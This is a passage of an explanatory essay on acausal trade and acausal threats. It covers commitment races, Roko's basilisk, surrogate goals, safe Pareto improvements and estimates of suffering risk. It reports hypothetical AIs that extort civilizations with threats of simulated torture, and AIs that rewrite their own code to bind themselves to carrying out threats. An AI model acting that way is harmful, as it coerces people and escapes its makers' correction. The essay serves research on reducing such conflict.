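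A commenter later defended the paper's position in the discussion of *The Upper Limit of Value* (2021), a forum post about the paper, arguing that infinite value depends on specific and improbable factual claims. The commenter adds that most choices don't involve such infinities, so finite decision theories should be enough. Another commenter thinks people probably do face infinite impacts if the decision theory behind one-boxing is correct. They disagree partly about cosmology and partly about whether correlations count as impacts, so a better estimate of the size of the universe would settle only the first part of the disagreement.

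### A large but finite world

Both mathematical problems disappear in a finite universe, because 2*N* copies are more than *N* and the proportion of A-civilizations doesn't depend on the order in which civilizations are listed. The evidentialist's wager again requires some minimum credence in EDT. Judging whether a particular deal is worthwhile doesn't require hyperreals or a prior over mathematical worlds.

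The agents may still not know the proportion. Suppose an A-civilization thinks there is an even chance that half of all civilizations are A and an even chance that three quarters are. If both possible universes contain *N* civilizations, the example deal has an expected gain for A-values of

0.5 × 0.5*N* − 0.5 × 0.25*N* = 0.125*N*.

But if the universe with more A-civilizations is three times as large, the expected result is a loss of 0.125*N*. This is ordinary uncertainty, and better evidence could reduce it.

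Someone who doesn't know whether the universe is finite might choose as if it were. If she sees a 10% chance that it is finite and thinks that infinite worlds are incomparable, she can compare her options only in the finite case. One participant in the discussion of *On infinite ethics* similarly suggests that even a small chance that time will end is a reason to prefer one endless series of benefits to another that would otherwise seem equally good. Another replies that both series still have infinite expected value, so a small chance of either would outweigh any guaranteed finite benefit.

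An expansionist can't decide by the finite case alone, because her rule also compares acts in infinite worlds, where the difference in value between two acts can exceed any finite stakes as the region grows. If she thinks A-civilizations make up three quarters of an infinite universe and half of a finite one, she should reject the example deal even if she considers the finite universe far more likely.

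## Whether threats can work without causal contact

The objections so far apply mainly to trade, in which both sides expect to gain. An acausal threat requires the same mutual prediction as a trade based on reciprocal modeling. It also requires an agent that will carry out the threat to its own detriment, even when doing so can no longer achieve anything.

### What an acausal threat requires

Consider again the civilization that loves monuments and threatens to create suffering in its own universe unless a compassionate civilization elsewhere builds some. The threat produces monuments only if four conditions hold:

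1. The monument lovers can predict how the compassionate civilization responds to their policy.
2. The compassionate civilization can predict the policy, including what the monument lovers want and what they will do if it refuses.
3. It would give in rather than let the suffering happen.
4. The monument lovers would create the suffering if they concluded that it had refused, even though neither side ever sees what the other does.

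The last condition is hard to meet. Once the monument lovers have concluded that the other civilization refuses, creating suffering would use up resources without producing any monuments. A follower of CDT wouldn't do it, and neither would an ordinary follower of EDT who was already sure of the refusal. To meet the condition, the monument lovers must therefore be updateless or able to bind themselves in advance.

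The compassionate civilization must also be able to tell whether the monument lovers have bound themselves to carry out their threat. If it would assume so regardless, they could get their monuments by bluffing, and if it would ignore them regardless, they would gain nothing by binding themselves. As with trade, each side's prediction must depend on what the other does, which brings back the loop of simulations within simulations. If the compassionate civilization follows CDT, it has no reason to give in unless it suspects that it is in the monument lovers' simulation.

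The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* tells a story in which all this happens. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) A prosperous future humanity simulates other ways its history might have gone. In half of the simulations, an AI that wants only paperclips takes over. This AI knows that some civilizations will simulate it, so it tells them that it will one day simulate them too and torture them if they aren't making paperclips. Ending the simulation doesn't help, because similar AIs exist elsewhere. The humans check its code, find that it isn't bluffing, and comply.

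In the story, the threatener has nearly everything it needs. The humans choose to simulate it and can read its code, and it can later identify them among all the civilizations that might exist.

### The threatener's calculation

Suppose a concession is worth 10 to the threatener and carrying out the threat costs it 1. If the target yields with probability *y*, and would have conceded nothing without the threat, the policy is worth

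10*y* − (1 − *y*) = 11*y* − 1.

Threatening pays if *y* is above 1/11, or about 9%. The cheaper the harm, the smaller the chance of success the threatener needs.

| Cost of carrying out the threat | Chance of yielding above which threatening pays |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% |

If the threatener knows that a target always refuses, *y* is zero and the threatener can only lose by making threats. One proposal is for the target to give in sometimes, but rarely enough that the threatener still expects to lose. A target that yields 8% of the time makes the threat worth 0.8 − 0.92 = −0.12, and if someone threatens it anyway, it sometimes avoids the harm by yielding. But the target has to know how much the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. If that loss is really 0.1, yielding 8% of the time makes the threat worth about 0.71.

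Refusing threats protects a target less well if threateners make mistakes about who refuses. Suppose a threatener roughly predicts how each of 10,000 civilizations would respond, commits to threatening some of them, and only later runs the detailed simulations that reveal who gave in. Of the 10,000, 9,800 would refuse and 200 would yield. The threatener gains 10 units from each civilization that yields and loses 1 unit by carrying out the threat against each that refuses, so threatening them all would lose 7,800 units. But if its rough predictions are 95% accurate, it correctly picks out 190 that would yield and wrongly picks out 490 that would refuse. Threatening these 680 produces a net gain of 1,410 units, although the threatener carries out the harm against the 72% that refuse.

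If the threatener loses only 0.01 by harming each civilization that refuses, it doesn't need to predict how individual civilizations will respond. By threatening all 10,000, it gains 2,000 from the 2% that comply and loses 98 by harming the rest. A civilization that refuses would then suffer because others comply.

The target can make a similar calculation. Suppose that, by its values, giving in is worth −10 and the threatened harm is worth −50. If threateners always target civilizations that yield, a policy of refusing is better if it leaves less than a 20% chance of harm. If the harm is worth −1,000,000, that chance has to be below 1 in 100,000. Agents that care about vast amounts of suffering may therefore be tempted to yield even to improbable threats, and threateners who can predict this have more reason to threaten them.

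### Why capable agents might be safe

Skeptics reply that an agent able to understand an acausal threat is also able to refuse it. To be a target, it has to understand that its policy affects how others treat it, and this gives it a reason to adopt a policy of not yielding. An updateless agent refuses XOR blackmail for a similar reason. Refusing also takes no resources, whereas acausal trade requires an agent to spend some on its partner. Someone can therefore think acausal trade is feasible and still expect acausal threats to be rare, because capable agents want others to predict that they will keep deals, but not that they will give in to threats.

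A target might also avoid thinking about threateners. Harming civilizations that have never considered the monument lovers gives them no incentive to build anything, so a threatener that cares about the resources it would use would leave them alone. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally recommended that a civilization bind itself to refuse threats before it simulates anyone who might make them. The civilization would also promise to retaliate with half as much harm as it suffers. If the threatener loses another 5 from retaliation, it loses 6 in total when a threat fails, and threatening is worthwhile only if the chance of yielding is above 37.5%. However, the threatener may regard the promise of retaliation as a threat too, and refuse to change its behavior in response.

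The post's author soon became less confident. A civilization working out what to commit to might accidentally imagine a threatener accurately enough for the threat to work. The author first put the chance that the solution works at 75%, but a few days later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. Avoiding all such thoughts would also mean giving up trade through reciprocal modeling. One participant in the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* suggests that threats might leave very few civilizations trading acausally, but finds it hard to believe that the number would fall to zero.

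Rival threateners also weaken one another. If one threatener demands monuments and another demands that nobody build any, giving in to either provokes the other. The effect is milder when demands only compete for resources. Suppose a target thinks there are 1,000 equally likely threateners, each demanding a tenth of its resources for a different purpose. Satisfying ten of them would use up everything it has and remove 1% of the danger. This argument is much weaker if one threatener is far more likely than the rest, or if many would accept the same concession.

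An evidentialist has a further reason not to make threats, because her choice is evidence about what similar agents do to her. Suppose her threat has an even chance of success, so it is worth 4.5 before she considers this evidence. Suppose also that she loses 30 on average from each threat against her, and that making a threat raises by 0.1 her probability that a given agent elsewhere threatens her. She then expects to lose 3 for each such agent, so threatening is a mistake if there are at least two of them.

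This argument relies on correlations between agents with different values, since agents with the same values have no reason to threaten each other. A skeptic who rejects evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) by denying those correlations can't rely on them here. The argument also has little effect on agents that are hard to threaten. For example, someone who only wants there to be as many monuments as possible has nothing to fear from a distant civilization that would never have built any.

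### Roko's basilisk

The best-known acausal threat comes from a 2010 post on LessWrong by a user called Roko. He argued that a future superintelligent AI, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped create it. People who foresaw this would then have a reason to help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post, and the idea became famous as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature that kills people who see it. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for people frightened by such ideas, a new user who is worried about them still contacts the forum's moderators about once a month.

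Roko's basilisk is a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who didn't help build it. Unlike a threatener in another universe, it would exist in the same world as its targets and could consult records of who had helped. Most decision theorists who have considered the argument still reject it. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't cause it to have been built sooner. It could have a reason to punish them only if their earlier predictions depended on whether it would really do so. But people today can't simulate a future superintelligence or read its code, so they would predict the same thing whether or not it later punished anyone, and the AI would do better to save the resources.

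The general arguments against threats apply too. There is no incentive to threaten people who wouldn't give in, and there could just as well be an AI that punishes people for having helped its rival. An AI might still punish people for reasons unrelated to incentives, but then helping to create it wouldn't reliably protect anyone.

### Commitment races

Refusal removes the incentive to make threats only if the threatener takes it into account before binding itself. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats. Such an agent therefore gains by binding itself before it learns what others have bound themselves to do. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed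 toward each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver wins by visibly throwing out her steering wheel, unless the other driver has just done the same.

In Kokotajlo's account, an agent loses a commitment race if it learns about another's commitment while it can still adapt to it, regardless of which agent committed first in time. This can happen between universes, because an agent can learn about a commitment by reasoning about whoever made it. An agent that thinks longer makes better decisions, but it may discover commitments that it then has to accommodate. So each agent has a reason to bind itself while it still knows little, even though all of them would do better if everyone thought first.

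A threatener may commit itself to a threat while expecting the target to yield. If the target refuses, the threatener is still committed, even if making the threat would have been irrational had it known about the refusal. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each create a successor bound to demand 60% of some resource. If there is a delay before either can verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand. Each could instead promise to back down if it discovered that their demands conflicted, but might worry that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more. Agents in separate universes can't shorten the delay by sending messages.

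*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* disputes that agents need to rush to commit. An agent can take as long as it likes to decide what to demand, provided it doesn't look at the other's commitment first. The post also proposes a rule that limits the damage from small clashes. Each side claims a share of a pie and destroys whatever the other takes beyond what that claim leaves over. It then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point it ends up short of its claim. If both claim 51%, each ends up with 47%, so they lose 6% of the pie instead of everything. The rule is much harsher when the claims are larger. Two claims of 55% leave each side with 35%, and two of 60% leave each with 20%.

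The author later found a flaw involving agents so rigid that they resemble a rock with an ultimatum written on it. Yielding to such a rock seems sensible if it became rigid without knowing that anyone would yield, since the yielding can't have encouraged it. But if sensible agents make that exception, agents that commit without that knowledge win after all. A commenter replies that refusing still punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If whoever made that decision had some idea of how others treat rocks, refusing makes such decisions rarer. Even a simple agent might anticipate that much about a more complex one.

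Threats can also occur when only some agents reason badly. If threats take few resources to make, a few agents that yield can make them worthwhile, as in the example with 10,000 civilizations. A threatener with a poor decision theory may also carry out threats that don't benefit it. The post argues that simple agents would have little power, and that if a cleverer agent built them, others could negotiate with the builder instead. This is plausible for an agent as simple as a rock, but an agent can be good at engineering and still make a foolish commitment.

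People rarely ruin each other this way, which might suggest that advanced agents won't either. Kokotajlo answers that an AI may care less about its reputation and, unlike a person, could make itself carry out a threat by changing its own code. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but thinks they are more likely to be one if acausal trade is real.

### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

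A policy of refusing threats requires a definition of a threat, and agents may not share one. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each bind themselves to punish bullies. One counts demands above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When the two AIs meet years later, they go to war.

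For example, suppose Alice and Bob must divide six star systems. Alice can use all six, but Bob can use only three. The Nash solution gives them three each, because this maximizes the product of their shares (3 × 3 is more than 4 × 2). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice four and Bob two, so that each gets two-thirds of what they could use. If each favors the solution that gives them more, Alice demands four and Bob demands three, which is one more than there are, and each believes the other is bullying them.

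On a common definition, a threat leaves its targets worse off than if the threatener had ignored them, whereas a hard bargain only withholds a benefit. Suppose the monument lovers offer to leave suffering out of some simulations in return for monuments. This is a trade if they would have run the same simulations for research anyway, and a threat if they plan to include suffering only in the hope of payment. To tell which it is, a distant civilization has to know what the monument lovers would have done if they couldn't influence anyone. Mistaking threats for trades would encourage threats, while mistaking trades for threats would mean turning down trades that would have prevented suffering.

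### Redirecting threats toward something harmless

Other proposals accept that threats may occur and try to make them less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed one such idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" in a blog post the following year. An agent gives itself, or an AI it builds, a new goal that nobody else cares about, such as preventing the creation of a meaningless pattern. It responds to threats against this goal as it would to threats against what it really values. If threateners choose to threaten the new goal, carrying out a failed threat creates the pattern instead of causing suffering.

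The threatener needs a reason to switch from threatening suffering to threatening the pattern. Suppose it gains 10 if the target yields, and if the target refuses, it loses 1 by creating suffering or 0.9 by creating the pattern. If the target yields to either threat half the time, threatening suffering is worth 4.5 and threatening the pattern is worth 4.55, so the threatener switches. But if the target yields to threats about the pattern only 49% of the time, they are worth about 4.44, and the threatener goes back to threatening suffering. The target must therefore take the surrogate almost exactly as seriously as its real values. It also still gives up as much as before when it yields, because the surrogate changes only what happens when it refuses.

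A target in causal contact with other agents could show them that it has changed its goals. DiGiovanni suggests that checking such a change may be easier than predicting how an agent would respond to every possible commitment. A threatener in another universe would have to deduce both that the target has adopted a surrogate goal and which one. It might easily guess that compassionate civilizations hate suffering, but find it nearly impossible to work out which of countless meaningless patterns one of them has chosen as a surrogate. Separated agents would need a surrogate goal that stands out to all of them, and nobody has identified one.

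Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* illustrates the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each lets a commission decide whether to send an army to claim it. If both commissions send one, there is a devastating war.

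The countries could instead forbid their commissions from raising armies, and tell them to treat a clash between two unarmed delegations as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face a choice with the same structure as before, so they will arguably make the same decisions. Whenever they would have gone to war, they now end up in a harmless standoff. Neither country has to predict what its commission will do or agree on who deserves the desert. But the instructions must be public and binding, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbor.

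### Improvements that depend on readable code

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether agents would want to use such improvements. In one example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting between their clients. One client's favorite time is worth 3 to her and 1 to the other, and a compromise time is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own client's favorite time, there is no meeting and both clients get 0.

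DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a program that can renegotiate. It works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and the other program accepts the same alternative, both switch to it. Here they would switch to the compromise time, so each person gets 1, the same as she would have received by giving in completely. The fallback therefore gives nobody a reason to insist more stubbornly. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about players' beliefs, each player always weakly prefers a program that guarantees at least this much.

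The argument depends on the assumptions that players read each other's source code, choose their programs independently, and don't expect others to treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni adds that an agent might demand more if it expects a fallback to limit the harm when demands clash. Its partner may then refuse to take part unless it can verify that the agent would have made the same demands without the fallback.

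Causally separated agents can easily choose their programs independently, because neither can announce its program first, but they also can't read each other's source code. An agent could try to infer from a model whether a distant program would renegotiate. A wrong guess does no further harm in the meeting example, since the people would have missed each other anyway, but in the desert example, a country that wrongly expects its neighbor to disarm loses the desert to the neighbor's army.

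| Remedy | What it relies on | Use without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing threats | The threatener predicting the refusal before it binds itself | Possible, but open to errors |
| Surrogate goal | The threatener knowing the new goal and how seriously the target takes it | Only if others can deduce the goal |
| Matching instructions (Oesterheld and Conitzer) | Public, binding instructions that depend on each other | Only if each side can deduce the other's instructions |
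| Renegotiating programs (DiGiovanni and colleagues) | Readable source code | Only with very accurate models |
| Promises with detectable breaches | Observing how the other side behaves | None |

The last row covers a version from *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025). In one form, players disarm by promising not to take certain actions, and anyone watching the game can detect a broken promise. This requires less transparency than reading the players' code, but agents in separate universes never see the game.

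Better models of other agents could encourage conflict as well as prevent it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that when agents can verify each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments may become more credible and therefore more attractive. Research on remedies is also at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which is training more people to work on safe Pareto improvements, estimates the current effort at about two and a half full-time staff.

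### Norms against threats

Another possible defense is a shared norm of the kind Critch proposes in *acausal normalcy*. He also believes that acausal trade involves no powerful information hazards (ideas that are dangerous just to know about) that survive careful reasoning. He bases this on having thought about the subject at length and proved some relevant theorems.

A shared norm would avoid some of the difficulties with the other remedies. If civilizations could all work out that others condemn threats, they wouldn't need to read each other's code or choose the same surrogate goal. The monument lovers do all their harm inside their own universe, so his main candidate, respect for boundaries, would have to be worded carefully to protect the beings they create there as well as the territory of the civilization they want to influence.

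A civilization could also agree with a norm and still violate it. One skeptical reader argues that people respect boundaries largely because those who violate them get hurt. Traders could refuse to deal with any civilization they predict makes threats, which would give a civilization that wants to trade some reason to stop. But a civilization that expects to gain more from threats than from trade would lose little, and traders would still have to work out who was making threats.

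## How much suffering acausal conflict could still cause

People who worry about s-risks disagree about how much to worry about acausal conflict. Drescher's forum post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* argues that preventing s-risks from AI should take priority over aligning AI with human values. In an online exchange about the post, one participant suggested that bad acausal dynamics are the most important s-risk. An AI in another universe might blackmail humanity's AI into torturing everyone, or humanity's AI might fail to make the trades that would have prevented the blackmail. Drescher replied that she had thought a lot about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and considered it very important, but could hardly think of a way for it to influence s-risks. She preferred to think about ordinary causal conflict, which has occurred throughout history and is speculative only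 when applied to AI. Another reader thought the blackmail scenario sounded lunatic.

Who is right depends on how acausal dealings would lead to suffering, and on how likely each step is.

### How acausal dealings could cause suffering

Acausal conflict could cause suffering most directly when a threat fails. If the target refuses and the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat, the threatener creates the suffering. Sotala and Gloor mention that civilizations might deliberately create suffering to extort agents who want to reduce it. They also discuss computers that might be designed to produce as much suffering as possible per unit of energy, which would suit a threatener who wants to use few resources. By one estimate they cite, a single star could support 10^25 minds. About 10^11 people have ever lived, so a threatener could use one star to create roughly 10^14 suffering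 minds for every person who has ever lived.

Traders can cause suffering without threatening anyone. A civilization looking for partners has to estimate which others exist, and it might do this by simulating how life evolves. Sotala and Gloor point out that such simulations could repeat the suffering of wild animals in Earth's history. A civilization that ran a million histories as detailed as Earth's could cause about a million times the suffering that has occurred on Earth, even if it never found a partner.

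Acausal trade could cause suffering in simulations only if detailed simulations can suffer and traders need to run them. *Acausal normalcy* argues that traders would do better to rely on arguments and proofs. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a forum post about testing how powerful agents treat weaker ones, suggests skipping the computations that involve suffering and guessing their results. The simulators could edit the simulated beings' memories so they never noticed the gaps. But only simulators who care about suffering would do this, and the guesses might be wrong if pain affects the decisions they want to predict.

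Traders might also cause suffering while producing what a partner wants. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that builds worker programs able to feel pain because pain is an efficient way to control their behavior. If such an AI agreed to build monuments for a distant civilization, more monuments would mean more suffering workers. But if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, most worker programs might feel nothing.

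A target that gives in to a threat avoids the threatened suffering but loses resources it might have used to prevent suffering elsewhere. Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld's *Acausal safety*, a funding proposal for research on how AI systems handle acausal interactions, warns that an aligned AI could lose all of humanity's resources by handling these interactions badly.

### How they could reduce it

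A compromise between many values would probably give some weight to avoiding suffering. Sotala and Gloor find reasons to avoid s-risks in several moral traditions, including rights-based theories and theories that prioritize the worst off. Classical utilitarians want to avoid suffering too, though they may accept a vast amount of it in exchange for even more happiness.

Suppose an agent that doesn't care about suffering has joined a compromise that gives 10% of the weight to reducing suffering and 90% to other goals. It could build painless workers, but this would take slightly more resources. It should build them if the gain from reduced suffering is more than nine times the loss to the other goals, measured on the compromise's common scale. Many ways of preventing suffering could meet that condition, because the agent would lose only a little efficiency.

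People who care mainly about suffering would have to make concessions in return. A commenter on *acausal normalcy* observes that ECL implies a single best compromise, so an agent's own values should influence her actions very little. An agent who cares mainly about suffering would spend much of her effort on art or knowledge, and rely on distant agents to spend some of theirs on preventing suffering. If those agents don't exist, or their choices aren't correlated with hers, she will have reduced less suffering than she could have.

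Civilizations could also give others resources in exchange for causing less suffering. One forum participant imagines an aligned AI giving up part of its territory to a species that eats its own babies, in return for the species eating fewer of them. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* stresses that humans who make such a trade with an AI in another branch to spare the Earth must hand over planets they could have filled with flourishing life. The post considers this a bad deal for a total utilitarian, but someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might gladly give up empty planets to prevent torture. But others might then learn to threaten torture to get resources.

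### Whether compassionate civilizations attract threats

Threats to create suffering only work against civilizations that care about suffering. A participant in an early discussion of s-risks therefore asked whether civilizations that hate suffering reduce the total amount, by preventing it and trading for less of it, or increase it, by giving others a reason to threaten to cause it. He guessed that mature civilizations reduce it, because immature ones probably provide much of the incentive for threats while having almost no influence, and mature ones add little to that incentive.

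Whether he is right may depend on how well threateners can tell the two kinds apart. Imagine 900 mature civilizations that always refuse threats, and 100 immature ones that sometimes give in. Each mature civilization prevents 10 units of suffering, and the immature ones prevent none. If threateners target only the immature ones and create an average of 50 units of suffering for each, they create 5,000 units in total, less than the 9,000 that the mature civilizations prevent. But if threateners can't tell them apart and target all 1,000 the same way, they create 50,000 units, far more than the mature civilizations prevent.

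The answer affects what people concerned about s-risks should want for humanity. If mature compassionate civilizations reduce suffering, preventing human extinction and preventing s-risks may be compatible. If such civilizations increase suffering, people who care mainly about s-risks have much less reason to help humanity survive and might even do harm by gaining influence.

### Expected suffering as a product

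For one target, such as a civilization descended from humanity, the expected suffering from acausal threats can be written as

*R* × *M* × *T* × *X* × *H*.

- *R* is the chance that capable agents reason acausally.
- *M* is the chance that they can model the target, if they do.
- *T* is the chance that they threaten it, if they can.
- *X* is the chance that they carry out the threat, if they make one.
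- *H* is the amount of suffering they then cause.

The objections affect different factors, and some of them push two factors in opposite directions.

| Objection | Factor it lowers | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may follow causal decision theory (CDT) | *R* | A possible simulator can still threaten a follower of CDT |
| Distant agents are too hard to model | *M* | A threatener may need to know little more than that the target hates suffering |
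| Choices aren't correlated across different values | None | Evidentialists lose a reason not to make threats, so *T* may rise |
| Infinite worlds have no agreed measure | None clearly | The total harm across all targets may be undefined |
| Capable targets refuse threats | *T* | *X* rises, because a refused threat is one that may be carried out |
| Carrying out a failed threat achieves nothing | *X*, and *T* if targets know this | The objection fails if threateners have bound themselves |

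Surrogate goals would lower *H*, because a threatener would create a meaningless pattern instead of suffering.

The next table gives two made-up cases, one with assumptions that favor the worry about threats and one with skeptical assumptions. It lists harm in multiples of all the suffering humans have ever experienced. The smaller threat causes a million times that amount. The larger one uses a whole star and causes 10^14 times that amount, if each mind suffers as much as an average human has.

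| | Generous case | Skeptical case |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| *M* | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| *T* | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| *X* | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a threat is carried out | 0.5% | 0.00001% |
| Expected harm, smaller threat | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm, larger threat | 5 × 10^11 | 10^7 |

The chance of harm is 50,000 times higher in the generous case, but the larger threat is 100 million times as harmful as the smaller one. So a skeptic who expects enormous but very unlikely threats should expect more suffering than a believer who expects smaller, fairly likely ones. Low probabilities alone don't make the expected harm negligible, so the skeptic must also argue that larger threats are correspondingly less likely, or refuse to let tiny probabilities guide her decisions.

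She has some reason to think larger threats are less likely, because carrying them out takes more resources. If a threat ten times as harmful is always a tenth as likely, the expected harm is the same at every size. But using up one star might matter little to a threatener that controls many galaxies, and *T* would then fall much more slowly than *H* rises.

### Why the factors can't be estimated separately

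Multiplying the average values of the factors can greatly underestimate the risk if the same conditions make several factors high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that acausal reasoning works well for advanced agents, in which case *R*, *M*, *T* and *X* are each 0.9. Otherwise each is 0.01. Each factor then averages 0.099, and multiplying the four averages gives about 0.0001. The actual chance that a threat is carried out is about 0.066, nearly 700 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the 10% case.

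Other connections between the factors make the product too high. Agents that are good at modeling may also be good at refusing threats, so that a high *M* goes with a low *T*. If *M* is 0.9 and *T* is 0.01 in half of all cases, and the reverse in the other half, then each averages 0.455. Multiplying these averages gives 0.207, but the true average of the product is 0.009.

A large world also contains many targets. If there are 10 billion and the skeptical figures apply to each, the expected number of threats carried out is 1,000. If the chances are independent, some of these threats are practically certain to be carried out. But capable agents may reason acausally either everywhere or nowhere, in which case there is a 90% chance that no threats are carried out and a 10% chance that about 10,000 are. A comment under Nguyen and Aldred's *ECL potential objections and FAQ* applies the same reasoning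 to unlikely successes.

### Objections that affect trade and threats differently

Some objections, if correct, would rule out much of the good that acausal dealings could do but leave most of the harm. If agents' choices are correlated only with those of agents who share their values, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gives a civilization that is indifferent to suffering no reason to spare anyone from it. But an agent can make threats without that correlation if it has an accurate model of its target.

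The difficulty of modeling also hinders trade more than threats in one respect. A trader has to find out what its partner wants and how to produce it, whereas a threatener can use the same kind of suffering against anyone who hates it. Some people who worry about s-risks also think extreme suffering is easier to produce than a comparable amount of good, because pain alone is enough for suffering while a good life takes more than pleasure. Others doubt this. The participant who asked about compassionate civilizations put the chance that good outcomes can be produced as efficiently as bad ones above 25%. Either way, a threatener's advantage is limited because the target must also be able to model the threatener.

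AI systems that followed causal decision theory (CDT) would neither practice ECL nor carry out threats that had failed, but they might still be easy to exploit. Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld argue that CDT leaves AI systems open to acausal money pumps, which are dealings that drain an agent's resources. They think these could make an AI effectively unaligned, because it would end up serving someone else's goals. If only some agents follow CDT, those agents could therefore miss the benefits of acausal trade and still suffer losses from threats.

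Other objections weaken threats more than trade. Capable agents have reason to refuse threats but not good deals. Doubts about updatelessness also matter more for threats, because a threatener has to cause harm after concluding that the threat failed. In trade, an agent can help a partner while still unsure what the partner will do.

The lack of a measure affects both acausal trade and acausal threats, because a trader needs to know what proportion of its possible partners would reciprocate, and a threatener needs to know what proportion of its targets would give in.

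For someone worried about suffering, the worst case is therefore one where agents with different values are only weakly correlated, agents model each other well, and many agents can bind themselves. If correlations are strong and few agents can bind themselves, acausal dealings might reduce suffering overall. Someone who doubts only the correlations should be more pessimistic about acausal dealings than someone who accepts the whole case for them.

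### Comparison with causal conflict

Causal conflict, between AI systems that can reach each other, requires fewer assumptions than acausal conflict. The systems know of each other, can observe much of what the others do, and don't need an unusual decision theory to make threats. Carrying out a threat can also deter later opponents who hear about it. If *R* and *M* are both set to 1, with the other factors unchanged, the chance that a threat is carried out is 10 times as high as for acausal conflict in the generous case (5% rather than 0.5%) and 10,000 times as high in the skeptical case (0.1% rather than 0.00001%).

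Drescher's estimate of s-risks from AI falls in a similar range. She thinks there is about a 90% chance that several powerful AIs will develop at around the same time, and that s-risks are 1% to 10% as likely as that. Allowing for more uncertainty, she considers anything from 0.1% to 10% about right for the period until shortly after the first superintelligence. These numbers are also guesses, but they concern agents that will certainly be able to affect one another.

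She also thinks causal conflict is relatively easy to prevent, because every somewhat rational AI would want to adopt a good way of avoiding it. Her example is escrow, in which someone holds what two parties are exchanging until both have delivered. One reader of *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* agreed that s-risks from AI conflict are a top priority but rejected this argument, because some rational AIs wouldn't avoid conflict by default and people would need to steer development toward those that would. There may also be several good but incompatible ways to cooperate, with each party preferring a different one.

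Agents in separate universes cannot use escrow, because nobody can hold goods for both of them. Anyone who thinks acausal threats are nearly as likely as causal ones should therefore not assume that preventing causal conflict would also prevent acausal conflict.

### What people on Earth could change

Individual humans are poor targets for acausal threats because, as a comment under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* points out, understanding a decision theory, even in great detail, is different from implementing it. People have more influence over what the AI systems they build will do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes two general approaches to the distant future: finding near-term events that could lock in massive suffering, and making later generations better able to use what they learn about coming s-risks. It names the deployment of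 powerful AI as an important way this lock-in could happen.

Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld think the way AI systems reason about decisions could be locked in. An AI that leans toward causal decision theory (CDT) would want its successors to do the same, and greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct this. They plan to test ways of improving AI systems' reasoning, for example by writing better training data. They might also work on policies for how AI systems handle harmful information about acausal interactions.

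Thomas Larsen, one of the project's funders, thinks it is promising but warns that the researchers may make no progress because the subject is so difficult. He also calls the work "sign uncertain", because even progress might not help overall. One reason for this concern is that making AI systems better at acausal reasoning raises *R* in the product above, which allows more threats as well as more trade, unless it also makes the systems better at refusing threats.

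Leaving these questions to future AI systems could go wrong, even though those systems will presumably understand them better than people do. An AI can excel at every task with checkable answers and still have views about acausal trade that its makers would reject after careful thought. No test would reveal the mistake, because the AI would never see what its distant partners did. The AI might also lock in a policy early to avoid learning something that a threatener could exploit.

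The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes safe Pareto improvements as a promising approach both to acausal safety and to conflict between AI systems in general. In 2026 the organization plans to turn its ideas for promoting them into concrete requests to AI companies, and it has studied when such efforts might backfire. If the improvements work without contact between the parties, they would lower *H*.

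The Center on Long-Term Risk has also investigated whether training AI systems on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. A spiteful AI would want to harm its opponents anyway, so it could carry out a failed threat without having committed to it beforehand. Preventing spite would therefore lower *X* in both kinds of conflict. The center has separately written up earlier internal research on an "overseer's manual" for avoiding serious mistakes in acausal trade.

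Work on causal conflict is less likely to affect *R* or *M*. One suggestion specific to acausal conflict is to build safeguards that keep early AI systems from modeling distant superintelligences. This would make the early systems harder to threaten, but it would also prevent them from trading through reciprocal modeling. Preventing AI systems from going to war also wouldn't protect the minds that suffer in their simulations or workforces. Rules about how AI systems may treat the minds they create could protect those minds, whether the systems create them to find distant trading partners or for another purpose.
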